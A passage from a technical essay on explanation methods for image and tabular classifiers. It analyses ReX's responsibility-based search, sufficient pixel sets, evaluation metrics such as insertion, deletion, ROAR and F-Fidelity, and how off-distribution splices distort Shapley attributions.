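The final set of pixels is guaranteed to be sufficient, because the last query confirmed that it restores the class, but it may not be minimal. ReX adds pixels strictly in order of rank and never checks whether it could now remove an earlier one. If the twentieth pixel made the first nineteen unnecessary, ReX would still keep all twenty. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are only approximately minimal, and argue that these are already so small that shrinking them further would be pointless.

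Even the guarantee of sufficiency can be fragile. ReX stops as soon as the original class is the top prediction, so the network's confidence in the final set is often very low. According to ReX's documentation, tiny rounding differences can make a set pass when the network processes 64 images at a time and fail when it processes one. Users can require a minimum confidence to avoid this, but the set will be larger.

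The search depends on the assumption that the pixels with the highest responsibility lie in the superpixels with the highest responsibility. Chockler and colleagues say the assumption can fail when important pixels are surrounded by very unimportant ones, especially in adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network.

ReX can return far more pixels than necessary when a smaller sufficient set is spread across several rectangles. Suppose a network outputs "bus" when given any 2,000 pixels of the upper left rectangle, and also when given four particular clusters of 40 pixels together, one in each rectangle. The upper left rectangle is enough on its own, so it gets a sufficient responsibility of 1 and the other three get 0. ReX then searches only the upper left rectangle and returns about 2,000 pixels. It misses the 160-pixel set because three of the clusters lie in rectangles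 that scored 0. Other random partitions would rarely help, because the clusters are far apart.

Chockler and colleagues report that they do not meet such cases in practice. This is hard to verify because doing so would require the exact responsibility of individual pixels. The explanations are small, so the search does find compact sets, but it may not find the most compact ones.

### Which responsibility the algorithm computes

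Chockler and colleagues say that ReX approximates sufficient responsibility, but their Algorithm 1, which scores the four rectangles, seems to compute something else. It gives each rectangle a score of 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of *masked* rectangles in any altered image that meets certain conditions. The formula has two conditions, that the rectangle is visible and that the image passes, and the accompanying text has a third, that masking the rectangle as well changes the class.

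We can test this on the example in which the network needs both left-hand rectangles and ignores the right-hand ones. With nothing masked, the photograph passes, and masking the upper left rectangle alone makes it fail. So *k* is 0 and the score is 1, and the same goes for the lower left one. But the paper's definition of sufficient responsibility gives 1/2 to each, because the smallest sufficient set has two members, and its discussion of this very example also says 0.5. Leaving out the condition in the text does not help, because the right-hand rectangles then score as much as the left-hand ones:

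| Rule | Upper left | Lower left | Upper right | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient responsibility, as defined | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm 1 with the condition in the text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm 1 without it, counting the unmasked image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm 1 without it, not counting the unmasked image | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second row gives counterfactual responsibility, with the masked rectangles as the witness. An earlier version of the ReX paper defined causes through witnesses, so the rule is probably left over from before the definition changed. Counting the *other visible* rectangles instead of the masked ones would fix the rule, at least for networks where unmasking more of the image never removes the class. In the example, *k* would then be 1 and each left-hand rectangle would score 1/2.

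ReX's documentation suggests that the software follows the definition rather than the printed rule. The *resp_maps* page, which describes the code that stores the scores, lists a function that computes responsibility from one altered image at a time and another that updates the maps with all the passing ones. The settings page refers to the "raw responsibility of a passing mutation", where a mutation is an altered image. A score for a single passing image could easily be 1 divided by the number of visible rectangles, which would give the 0.5 in the paper's example. It does not look like the minimum over many images that Algorithm 1 requires. The documentation does not state the formula, so this is an inference.

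If the inference is right, a ReX map shows what would be enough to restore the class, not how close the network was to changing its classification. Under the printed rule, a rectangle that is sufficient alone could tie with one that needs a partner, like the guarantor and the savings in the loan example. The mismatch matters less for where ReX searches, because by default it follows the passing coalition with the smallest area, whatever the scores are. Dividing by area then affects the pixel ranking more than the difference between 1/2 and 1 does.

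Some optional settings produce scores that neither definition covers. One setting multiplies a score by the depth of the search, which sharpens the peaks but allows scores above 1. Another subtracts the scores of failing images from the map. Both are heuristics for producing cleaner maps, and anyone comparing ReX maps from two studies should check that the settings match.

### One photograph with several explanations

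ReX produces a responsibility map and a sufficient set of pixels. The map often has more than one peak, and each peak may contain its own sufficient set. For the bus, Chockler and colleagues extract two explanations from the same ranking. One is the rear tyre, which is sufficient alone. The other is built around the front tyre, which is not sufficient alone, and also includes a small piece of the rear tyre.

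*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes MultEX, a search for alternative explanations that is now part of ReX. The current tool launches ten "spotlights", small regions with an initial radius of 20 pixels, and looks for a sufficient set inside each. If it finds none, it enlarges the spotlight by 20 per cent at a time and eventually moves it. The user can forbid overlap between explanations or allow some.

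The number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. If any 10 of 20 superpixels are enough for a class, there are 184,756 such sets, which is too many to show a user. In ReX's tutorial, the tool finds ten explanations for a photograph of a peacock and can select six that share no pixels.

Having six separate explanations also limits counterfactual responsibility if unmasking pixels never removes the class. Undoing the decision then requires masking at least one pixel in each of the six sets, so no pixel's counterfactual responsibility can exceed 1/6, whatever its sufficient responsibility is. Real networks do not always meet this condition, but the result shows how redundant the evidence for "peacock" is.

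A single explanation can also hide a mistake. ResNet50 labels one photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket", and MultEX found three sufficient sets for this label. Two contain part of the racket, and the network gives each a probability of about 0.23. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, with a probability of 0.25. A tool that returned only one of the racket sets would suggest that the network had correctly learned what a racket looks like. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening call the third set a concerning finding, and it suggests that the network associates rackets with what tennis players wear. The set doesn't show that the shorts were needed for the label, since the racket was also visible.

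A set of pixels is necessary if masking it changes the decision, as in counterfactual responsibility. Masking the shorts in the tennis photograph would probably not change the label, because either racket set could still support it. A necessary set would have to disrupt all three explanations at once.

A sufficient set also doesn't explain the network's confidence. A probability of a quarter is low for "tennis racket", even if every other class scores lower. MultEX accepts a confidence threshold, and for the peacock it found small sets that the network classified more confidently than it did the whole photograph. This can happen because the rest of a picture can contain evidence for other classes. *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification* (2025), which also uses ReX, addresses both gaps by looking for sufficient sets, necessary sets,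 and complete sets, which reproduce the original confidence as well as the class.

Requiring the class to rank first is stricter than the rule in SAG, an earlier tool for finding multiple explanations. SAG accepts any combination of patches that gives the class a probability above a chosen threshold, even if another class scores higher. According to Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, this rule can produce thousands of explanations for one image. SAG also needs the network's gradients, which the owner of a proprietary system may not provide.

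### How much of an image different networks need

The size of a sufficient set depends on the network as well as the photograph. Chockler and colleagues ran ReX on three networks: ResNet50, the larger and more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-Large, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They used four collections of photographs. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled pictures, VOC2012 and ECSSD come with human-drawn outlines of the objects, and "Photobombing" consists of ImageNet pictures to which they had added black patches. The average explanation covered these shares of the image:

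| Photographs | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| VOC2012 | 4.3% | 3.6% | 22.1% |
| ECSSD | 4.2% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Photobombing | 3.0% | 3.0% | 14.0% |

The two convolutional networks need about the same share of an image's pixels, and the transformer needs roughly five times as much. The transformer's share also varies more between images, with a standard deviation on ImageNet of 13 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for ResNet50. Chockler and colleagues also found a gap when they used LIME to rank the pixels and extracted sufficient sets in the same way, so it does not come from ReX's search alone. With LIME, the average on ImageNet was 6.5 per cent for ResNet50 and 22.5 per cent for the transformer.

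The sets also differ in how much of them lies on the object. On VOC2012, 64 per cent of the average explanation is inside the object's outline for ResNet50 and 63 per cent for ConvNeXt-Large, but only 55 per cent for the transformer. All three networks can therefore label an image partly from pixels that a person would call background.

Three networks are too few to show that transformers use more of a picture than convolutional networks do, especially since these three also differ in size and training. The transformer's patches could also explain the difference. ViT-B/32 first cuts the image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each square into a single list of numbers. If a small fragment occupies only a corner of a square, the masking value fills the rest and dominates what the network receives from that square. A transformer with smaller patches might need fewer pixels, even if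 it used the same parts of the object.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses ReX to compare how much information different classifiers need. Such studies use the size of an explanation to describe the network, whereas comparisons between explanation tools use it as a measure of quality. These uses can conflict. If an explanation covers a fifth of the image, the tool may have searched badly or the network may need that much of the image, and we can't tell which from the size alone.

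## What the measured comparisons show

Chockler and colleagues first compare ReX with its rivals by explanation size. They ran nine tools on the same photographs and networks, and ReX found the smallest sufficient sets throughout. Two other studies compare responsibility with Shapley values on Boolean formulae and on financial tables. In all three studies, the researchers had helped develop one of the competing scores, so their choice of measures and settings needs scrutiny.

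### Insertion and deletion curves

We draw an insertion curve by starting from a fully masked image and restoring the pixels in the order a tool ranks them, recording the probability of the original class after each step. A good ranking makes the probability rise early, so the area under the curve is large. We draw a deletion curve by starting from the complete image and masking the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking should make the probability fall early and leave a small area. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both curves in 2018, along with an explanation tool called RISE.

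Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the network's probability for the complete image so that they can compare photographs the network classifies with different levels of confidence. As a result, an insertion score can exceed 1. Suppose the network gives "ladybug" a probability of 0.6 for the complete photograph but 0.9 when shown only the highest-ranked tenth of its pixels, because the rest of the picture contains evidence for other classes. The curve then reaches 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6) at a tenth of the pixels and falls to 1 as the others are added.

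The two curves correspond roughly to the two kinds of responsibility. Insertion measures how quickly a ranking restores a decision, and deletion measures how quickly it undoes one. A ranking can do well on only one of them. For the peacock with six separate explanations, restoring any one is enough to recover the class, but masking one leaves five others that are each still sufficient. Since ReX ranks pixels by how well they restore the class, we should expect it to do better on insertion.

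### ReX against eight other tools

Four of the eight tools are KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The others are RISE, which averages the network's output over many random masks; Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer; NoiseTunnel, which averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image; and LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. None of these returns a sufficient set, so Chockler and colleagues added ReX's own final step to all of them, restoring pixels in ranked order until the original class came back. The averages on ImageNet were:

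| Tool | ResNet50: size | Insertion | Deletion | ViT-B/32: size | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 | 62.8% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33.6% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 0.76 | 0.13 | 39.0% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | not run | not run | not run |
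| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 38.7% | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 47.1% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 54.8% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The comparisons cover all twelve combinations of three networks and four collections of photographs. ReX has the smallest explanations in all twelve and the best insertion score in seven. LIME has the best insertion score in the other five, which include all four collections on the vision transformer. GradientSHAP has the lowest deletion score in eleven. Grad-CAM does nearly as well as ReX on the two convolutional networks but very badly on the transformer, which has no convolutional layer near its output for Grad-CAM to use.

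Grad-CAM takes almost no time to produce a map, while the other gradient methods take about 3 seconds per image, LIME and ReX about 4, and RISE about 10.

The result on size is the least surprising, because ReX searches for small sufficient sets and the test measures their size. GradientSHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to a probability, which doesn't favour compact sets. The comparison is good evidence that ReX finds small sufficient sets. It would support a broader claim about the quality of explanations only if we already agreed that an explanation should be a small sufficient set.

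Explanation size also depends on how finely a map scores the image. GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients score each pixel separately, so their top-ranked pixels may be scattered across the object, and a network has difficulty classifying isolated pixels on a plain background. NoiseTunnel mainly smooths the Integrated Gradients map, but this reduces the explanation size on ResNet50 from 40.6 to 18.5 per cent. A fairer test of whether GradientSHAP had found the right region would average its scores over superpixels before ranking them.

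### KernelSHAP with 25 queries

On ResNet50, KernelSHAP needs two thirds of the image to restore the class. The settings are a more likely reason than the one Chockler and colleagues suggest, which is that the method is not well suited to explaining images.

Every tool ran at its default settings, and all of the competitors except RISE came from Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. Captum's *KernelShap* treats each input number as a separate feature by default and uses 25 samples, according to the source code, although one line of the documentation gives 50. The first two samples are the complete image and the fully masked image, which leaves 23 random coalitions. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 features, so KernelSHAP's regression has 25 equations for 150,528 unknowns.

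Infinitely many sets of scores fit such a regression perfectly. The software returns a solution in which two colour values that were in the same random coalitions get the same score, wherever they are in the image. Most of the coalitions are also nearly useless, because Captum picks their sizes according to the Shapley weights. With this many features, about 63 per cent of the coalitions keep less than 1 per cent of the image or more than 99 per cent.

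KernelSHAP's ranking should be close to random, and the measurements are consistent with this. An image with a random quarter of its pixels restored looks the same, on average, as one with a random three quarters deleted, so a random ranking has equal insertion and deletion scores. KernelSHAP's two scores differ by at most 0.01 in each of the twelve combinations, while GradientSHAP's differ by about 0.4 or more.

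Captum's documentation recommends grouping image pixels into superpixels. LIME almost certainly ran on superpixels in this comparison, since Chockler and colleagues say it depends on a separate segmentation program. KernelSHAP apparently did not, although Captum builds it on the same code as LIME. The *KernelShap* in another library, PnPXAI, also takes 25 samples but groups the pixels by default, so "KernelSHAP at default settings" can mean different things in different libraries.

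ReX also used many more queries, probably around 2,000 per image, judging by its tutorial run. With a similar number of queries and a grid of 16 patches, the Shapley estimators that Fumagalli and colleagues tested were typically accurate to about 0.01. The 66.9 per cent in the table is evidence against running KernelSHAP on raw pixels with 25 samples, but it is almost no evidence about Shapley values for images in general.

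### What a random ranking scores

The KernelSHAP row is still useful, because it shows roughly what chance would achieve on each measure.

Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion curves are a poor measure of quality. In one of their examples, a photograph of a starfish, ReX's map has an insertion score of 0.97, which looks excellent, and a deletion score of 0.32, which looks mediocre. The map has four separate peaks, each containing a sufficient set, so the classification doesn't change until the deletion has worked through all four. A photograph of a bison, whose map has a single peak, gets a deletion score of 0.10. They conclude that a low deletion score requires either an image with one explanation or a tool that finds only one and makes its remaining deletions almost at random.

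This shows that a high deletion score doesn't make an explanation wrong, though deletion may still measure something useful about the ranking. A tool could rank a few vital pixels from each of the four peaks first, and masking these would quickly undo the decision. Someone who wants to know what the decision depended on would find that ranking more useful than a complete list of the first peak's pixels.

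The random ranking provides a stronger objection. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, KernelSHAP's deletion score is 0.26, which is better than ReX's 0.34, LIME's 0.33 and Grad-CAM's 0.41, even though the insertion scores of these three tools show that they find more relevant pixels than chance does. Their deletion scores are probably worse because masking random pixels speckles the whole photograph and ruins its texture everywhere, while masking a compact region leaves the rest intact. On the transformer the order reverses, with 0.35 for KernelSHAP and 0.20 for ReX. The deletion score on ResNet50 thus depends partly on how much speckle disrupts that network. GradientSHAP's 0.10 is far below the random score, so its ranking does contain information about which pixels change the decision when masked, though some of its lead may come from the same effect.

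On ECSSD with ResNet50, 62 per cent of ReX's average explanation lies inside the human-drawn outline of the object, compared with 67 per cent for Grad-CAM, 65 for LIME and 24 for KernelSHAP. On VOC2012, ReX has 64 per cent and every other tool has 33 or less. Oddly, all eight competitors do much better on ECSSD than on VOC2012, most of them by a factor of nearly two, while ReX scores about the same on both. ReX might have a real advantage in cluttered scenes, or its VOC2012 figure might come from a different calculation. The ECSSD result, where Grad-CAM and LIME score higher than ReX, is safer to rely on.

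For the "Photobombing" pictures, the measure is how much of the explanation lies outside the added black patches. On ResNet50, ReX scores 97 per cent and KernelSHAP 92 per cent. KernelSHAP's score is presumably this high because the patches cover only about 8 per cent of the picture, so an explanation placed at random would score about 92 per cent. Surprisingly, the other seven tools score between 85 and 91 per cent, so they include the patches more often than chance would. These tools may include a patch even when the network treats it as irrelevant, perhaps because it has sharp edges or lies near the object.

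Chockler and colleagues also cite *MRxaI* (2025), in which Blake and colleagues compared a similar group of tools on brain scans. LIME did poorly because its segmentation program divided the scans into medically meaningless pieces. ReX, which needs no segmentation, did well. Chockler and Kelly co-wrote that study too, so it extends the evidence to a new kind of image but isn't an independent check.

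### Removing pixels and retraining

Insertion, deletion and explanation size all depend on how a network responds to heavily masked images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how misleading that response can be. ResNet-50 classifies 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

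Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), includes this retraining. For each explanation method, they score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, train five new networks on the result, and measure their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means that the method's top-ranked pixels were more informative. An artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carry information shows why retraining helps. If a method wrongly ranks the 12 useless features first, accuracy still drops quickly in an ordinary deletion test, which makes the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stays level until the informative features start to be removed.

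On three large image collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to a Shapley estimator, DeepLIFT SHAP, on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. It also reports that Grad-CAM was among the methods that did find important pixels.

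Retraining also changes what is being tested, because the new network may use different evidence from the old one. Suppose a network recognizes tennis rackets only by the players' shorts, and an explanation method correctly ranks the shorts first. ROAR removes the shorts from every picture, and the retrained network learns to recognize the rackets themselves. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that accuracy may hold up until every redundant copy of the information is gone, but they argue that testing at several levels of removal makes the eventual drop visible.

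Another difficulty is information leakage. If a method cuts a bird out of a photograph exactly along its outline, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to classify the holes. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, credit this objection to Rong and colleagues. The test also seems to favour blurry maps over sharp ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this bias is persistent in ROAR and in a related test, ROAD. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing one method's map improved its score, which is consistent with this bias.

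F-Fidelity avoids leakage by training without any explanations. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the network on images with random pixels removed, up to a fixed share β of the image, and use this copy to test every explanation method. Two scores measure how much accuracy drops when they remove randomly chosen pixels, one for pixels inside the explanation and the other for pixels outside it. They never remove more than the share β, so the test images resemble those used for fine-tuning. For example, if β is 10 per cent and the image has 50,176 pixels, they can remove at most about 5,000, even where a rule to remove half of a 20,000-pixel explanation would take out 10,000.

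Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the output of a good explanation method, so that they knew the correct order of quality in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. The version without fine-tuning sometimes rated a completely random method above one whose output matched the known answer.

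F-Fidelity could make the comparison of rankings fairer, but it limits how many pixels can be removed, so it can't test ReX's main claim that its explanations are sufficient for the classification. ReX's average explanation for ResNet50 on ImageNet has about 1,700 pixels, and to confirm that they are sufficient we have to mask the other 48,500. With the limit, β, at 10 per cent, the test would remove at most a tenth of the image from outside the explanation, and the network would probably keep its classification whether or not the 1,700 pixels were sufficient. Removing pixels from inside the explanation could instead make a sufficient explanation look insufficient, because the network may keep its classification by using another sufficient set of pixels.

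### Formulae with known answers

We can calculate what each input to a Boolean formula contributed instead of inferring it from masked images. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated ten random formulae for each size from three to ten variables. One group is monotonic and uses only AND and OR, so changing an input from false to true can never turn the output from true to false. The non-monotonic group also uses NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For each formula, they trained a small network to perfect accuracy with 12 inputs, of which any the formula didn't use were irrelevant. For every possible combination of input values, they compared the exact counterfactual responsibility with the scores from seven explanation methods, including B-ReX, their adaptation of ReX to Boolean inputs.

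They measure the disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two ways of dividing a total. If *p* and *q* are the shares that two methods give to the features, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two methods give credit to entirely different features. Leaving out one weak method that multiplies the gradient by the input, the average divergences from responsibility were:

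| Method | Non-monotonic, 3 variables | Non-monotonic, 10 variables | Monotonic, 3 variables | Monotonic, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.021 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.046 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.139 | 0.269 | 0.094 | 0.175 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.127 | 0.206 |

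B-ReX scores best in every column, but the methods are compared against responsibility, which is what B-ReX estimates. Even exact Shapley values would score worse. For the loan applicant with a guarantor, a job and savings, counterfactual responsibility gives each feature a third of the total, while the exact Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The divergence between them is 0.08 (or 0.06 with natural logarithms). Sampled Shapley values have an average divergence of 0.094 on monotonic formulae with three variables, so much of that average may come from the difference in definitions rather than sampling error. Sufficient responsibility, the score ReX is supposed to approximate, also diverges from counterfactual responsibility in the loan example, by 0.02.

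The two definitions differ more on XOR. XOR is the earlier loan rule that approves people with exactly one of job and savings, under which someone with both gets a responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 0 for each feature. The Shapley values are 0 because each input raises the output by 1 if we restore it first and lowers it by 1 if we restore it second. These effects can't cancel exactly in a sample of 25 orderings, because 25 is odd, so the estimates will be small random numbers with opposite signs. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to this sensitivity to sampling, but more samples would only bring both estimates closer to 0, which is still far from the responsibility of 1. It is also unclear how they converted negative scores into the shares that the divergence requires.

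The settings put the Shapley methods at a further disadvantage. The tools again came from Captum at its defaults, which means 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 25 orderings for Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling*. The label in the results table is only "Shapley Values", which could also refer to Captum's exact version, but that version goes through every ordering and would need about 5.7 billion queries for 12 inputs. A simpler program could have computed the exact values from 4,096 queries, one for each coalition, so sampling was unnecessary. Captum's default baseline of 0 is also a poor choice here. If 0 stands for "false", masking a false input changes nothing, and its Shapley value is 0 however much the output depended on it. If the network encodes truth values differently, for example as −1 and 1, then 0 is a value that never appeared in its training inputs.

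B-ReX probably queried each formula directly rather than a neural network. In its published definition, B-ReX queries the formula and masks a variable by setting it to "Unassigned", a third truth value. In this logic, "false AND unassigned" is false, while "true AND unassigned" is unassigned. A network trained only on true and false inputs has no such value. According to the paper, the team trained the networks to test gradient-based methods. Some doubt remains because the paper also states that each method ran "on a model" for each formula.

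If so, B-ReX got much better information than a network can provide. If the formula comes out true with six variables unassigned, it is true for all 64 ways of assigning them. One query to the formula can therefore replace 64 queries to a network, and its answer is never off-distribution. The good score would then show that B-ReX's search finds responsibilities accurately when every query gets a reliable answer, but not how well the method explains a neural network.

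The same study contains a less circular test, which repeats earlier work by Tritscher and colleagues. Under their standard, a feature is relevant if it decides the value of the part of the formula directly above it. A method passes on an input if its top-ranked features are exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX passed on 99 per cent of inputs for AND, 99 per cent for OR and 100 per cent for XOR, while sampled Shapley values passed on 88, 88 and 69 per cent. For two XORs joined by an AND, B-ReX passed on only 64 per cent, the plain gradient on 77, DeepLIFT on 73 and Shapley values on 54. B-ReX therefore keeps part of its advantage under a different standard, but the doubt about what it queried remains.

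### Credit and fraud data

In the oldest of the three comparisons, from 2020, Bertossi and colleagues tested their RESP score against SHAP on real financial records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. They trained a two-layer network to predict which customers would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment, and explained the 1,020 test cases it classified as bad risks. The network is simple enough to read directly, so they also had a third explanation for each case, from a method Chen and colleagues had designed for this kind of model. This method sorts the features into ten groups, picks the two groups that contribute most to the predicted risk, and lists up to two features from each.

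Bertossi and colleagues compared the top four features from each method using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of four that share one feature score 0.14, and two that share two features score 0.33. The averages were 0.28 for RESP and the direct reading, 0.21 for SHAP and the direct reading, and 0.26 for RESP and SHAP. On average, then, any two methods agreed on only one or two features out of four. Bertossi and colleagues describe RESP as "very close" to the direct reading, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.28.

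RESP's average may be a little low because the program gave no explanation for 101 customers. To save time, it changed at most one feature besides the one it was scoring, which was not enough for those customers. The direct reading shared a feature with RESP for 87 per cent of all customers and with SHAP for 88 per cent. Among the customers whom RESP could explain, the figure for RESP rises to about 96 per cent.

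The largest disagreement was over the time since the last credit inquiry. RESP and the direct reading both ranked it first more often than any other feature, but SHAP never did. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this to using only the recorded customers as the population model for SHAP. Good and bad outcomes are about equally common at each value of this feature, so knowing it alone barely changes the expected outcome. Once SHAP also fixes a few other features, hardly any recorded customers match, and fixing one more changes nothing. They consider this an artefact and expect a better population model to remove it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the choice of score from that of the population model.

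The direct reading is also a doubtful standard. For one customer, it ranked two features about late payments above an external risk estimate. Raising that estimate from 61 to 81 would have reversed the decision, while changing either late-payment feature would not. Bertossi and colleagues count this against the direct reading, so where the two methods differ, they again judge an explanation by whether changing a single feature would reverse the decision. They also praise RESP for producing the most varied top features across customers, but variety alone doesn't show that an explanation is good, since a random ranking would vary even more.

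A second experiment used 846 card transactions that a logistic regression model had flagged as fraud. Both scores required dividing the continuous features into ranges. With 500 ranges per feature, the average Jaccard coefficient was 0.22. RESP gave much the same top features with 10 ranges as with 500. SHAP's results became less informative as the ranges narrowed, because it relied only on recorded transactions and fewer of them matched.

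Bertossi and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP on the credit data. It took 0.78 seconds per customer, compared with 19.8 for their exact SHAP program, but for 58 per cent of customers the two programs agreed on no more than two of the top four features. The average Jaccard coefficient was 0.44. They attribute the gap to KernelSHAP's approximation, but some of it must come from a difference in what the programs compute. KernelSHAP estimates interventional Shapley values and the exact program computes conditional ones, so the two would differ even with unlimited samples.

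## What off-distribution queries do to Shapley attributions

When KernelSHAP explains a decision about a credit customer, it fills in the absent features with values from unrelated customers, which can produce a customer who could not exist. The network still returns a probability for this customer, and the Shapley formula gives that probability as much weight as one for a real customer.

### Splices and unconstrained outputs

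A splice is an input that combines kept values with fillers from elsewhere. Shapley values depend heavily on splices because every coalition size has the same total weight. With 20 features, only the coalition of all 19 others involves a comparison with the real input. If the fillers come from a real example, the empty coalition involves a comparison with that unaltered example. The other 18 coalition sizes, which have 90 per cent of the weight, involve only comparisons between splices.

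Training does not directly constrain a network's outputs on spliced inputs. Those outputs depend on the architecture, the initial weights and how the fitted function happens to extend beyond the data. Two networks can therefore agree on every real input and still have different Shapley values.

Suppose a network uses only a customer's job and savings, and every customer has both or neither, in equal numbers. The data determine two outputs, 1 for a customer with both and 0 for a customer with neither. They don't determine the output *a* for someone with only a job or the output *b* for someone with only savings. For a customer with both, and with 0 as the baseline, the Shapley values are

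φ(job) = (1 + a − b)/2 and φ(savings) = (1 − a + b)/2

Any choice of *a* and *b* fits the data perfectly:

| What the network computes | *a* | *b* | Score of job | Score of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| job | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| savings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| job AND savings | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| job OR savings | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a raw score with an odd value for "job only" | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

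No test on real customers can distinguish these five networks. The two scores always add up to the full output of 1, so checking their sum doesn't reveal the problem either. Interventional scores vary in the same way but are half as large, because half of the customers who supply the filler values have both features. Conditional scores are 1/4 for each feature in every row, because everyone with a job also has savings.

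More features leave more room for such differences. Frye and colleagues point out that if an expression equals zero on real data, we can add it to any of the model's inputs without changing the output on those data. With the seven abalone measurements and six such expressions, there would be 42 independent ways to do this. Researchers have also shown that someone can alter a model's off-distribution behaviour to make its attributions hide its reliance on a sensitive feature.

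Some distortions don't change the ranking of features. Suppose masking lowers the probability of the original class by an amount that depends only on how many features we mask. By additivity and symmetry, this changes every feature's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But when Jain and colleagues masked the flatworm photograph, the wrong label depended on which patches they blacked out. A distortion like that moves credit from one feature to another, and sampling more coalitions does not remove it.

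Some programs replace each absent feature with a value drawn separately from that feature's column, so the replacements can conflict with one another as well as with the kept values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods with human analysts, notes that this makes the off-distribution problem worse. The analysts still rated this variant the clearest, so an explanation that people find clear may depend on impossible inputs.

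### Outliers that splicing creates

Frye and colleagues measured how much off-distribution queries distort Shapley attributions, using synthetic data for which they knew the correct explanation. Each dataset has 10,000 points with 20 features, and each point has a hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature is a separate noisy reading of the hidden value. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. For example, an outlier's first five features might be near 0 and the other fifteen near 1. The correct explanation of an outlier is that its first five features break the pattern.

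Frye and colleagues generated a dataset at each of several noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15, and trained an isolation forest on each dataset. An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees that flags points it can separate from the rest in a few steps. Every forest classified the data with 100 per cent accuracy. Because the researchers had chosen the distributions themselves, they could draw the fillers exactly, without estimation. They counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values.

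With interventional values, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at a noise level of 0.15. For one outlier, the seventh feature scored higher than the second, fourth and fifth. With conditional values, the error rate was "dramatically lower" across the whole range, though the paper only plots this rate and doesn't give the numbers.

Splicing causes these errors by creating new outliers. Suppose a coalition keeps ten of the fifteen ordinary features, all near 1, and takes the other ten values from a random point. About half the time, that point's switch is 0, so the splice has ten features near 1 and ten near 0. This mixture is more extreme than the real outlier. The forest therefore flags it, and the ordinary features share the credit.

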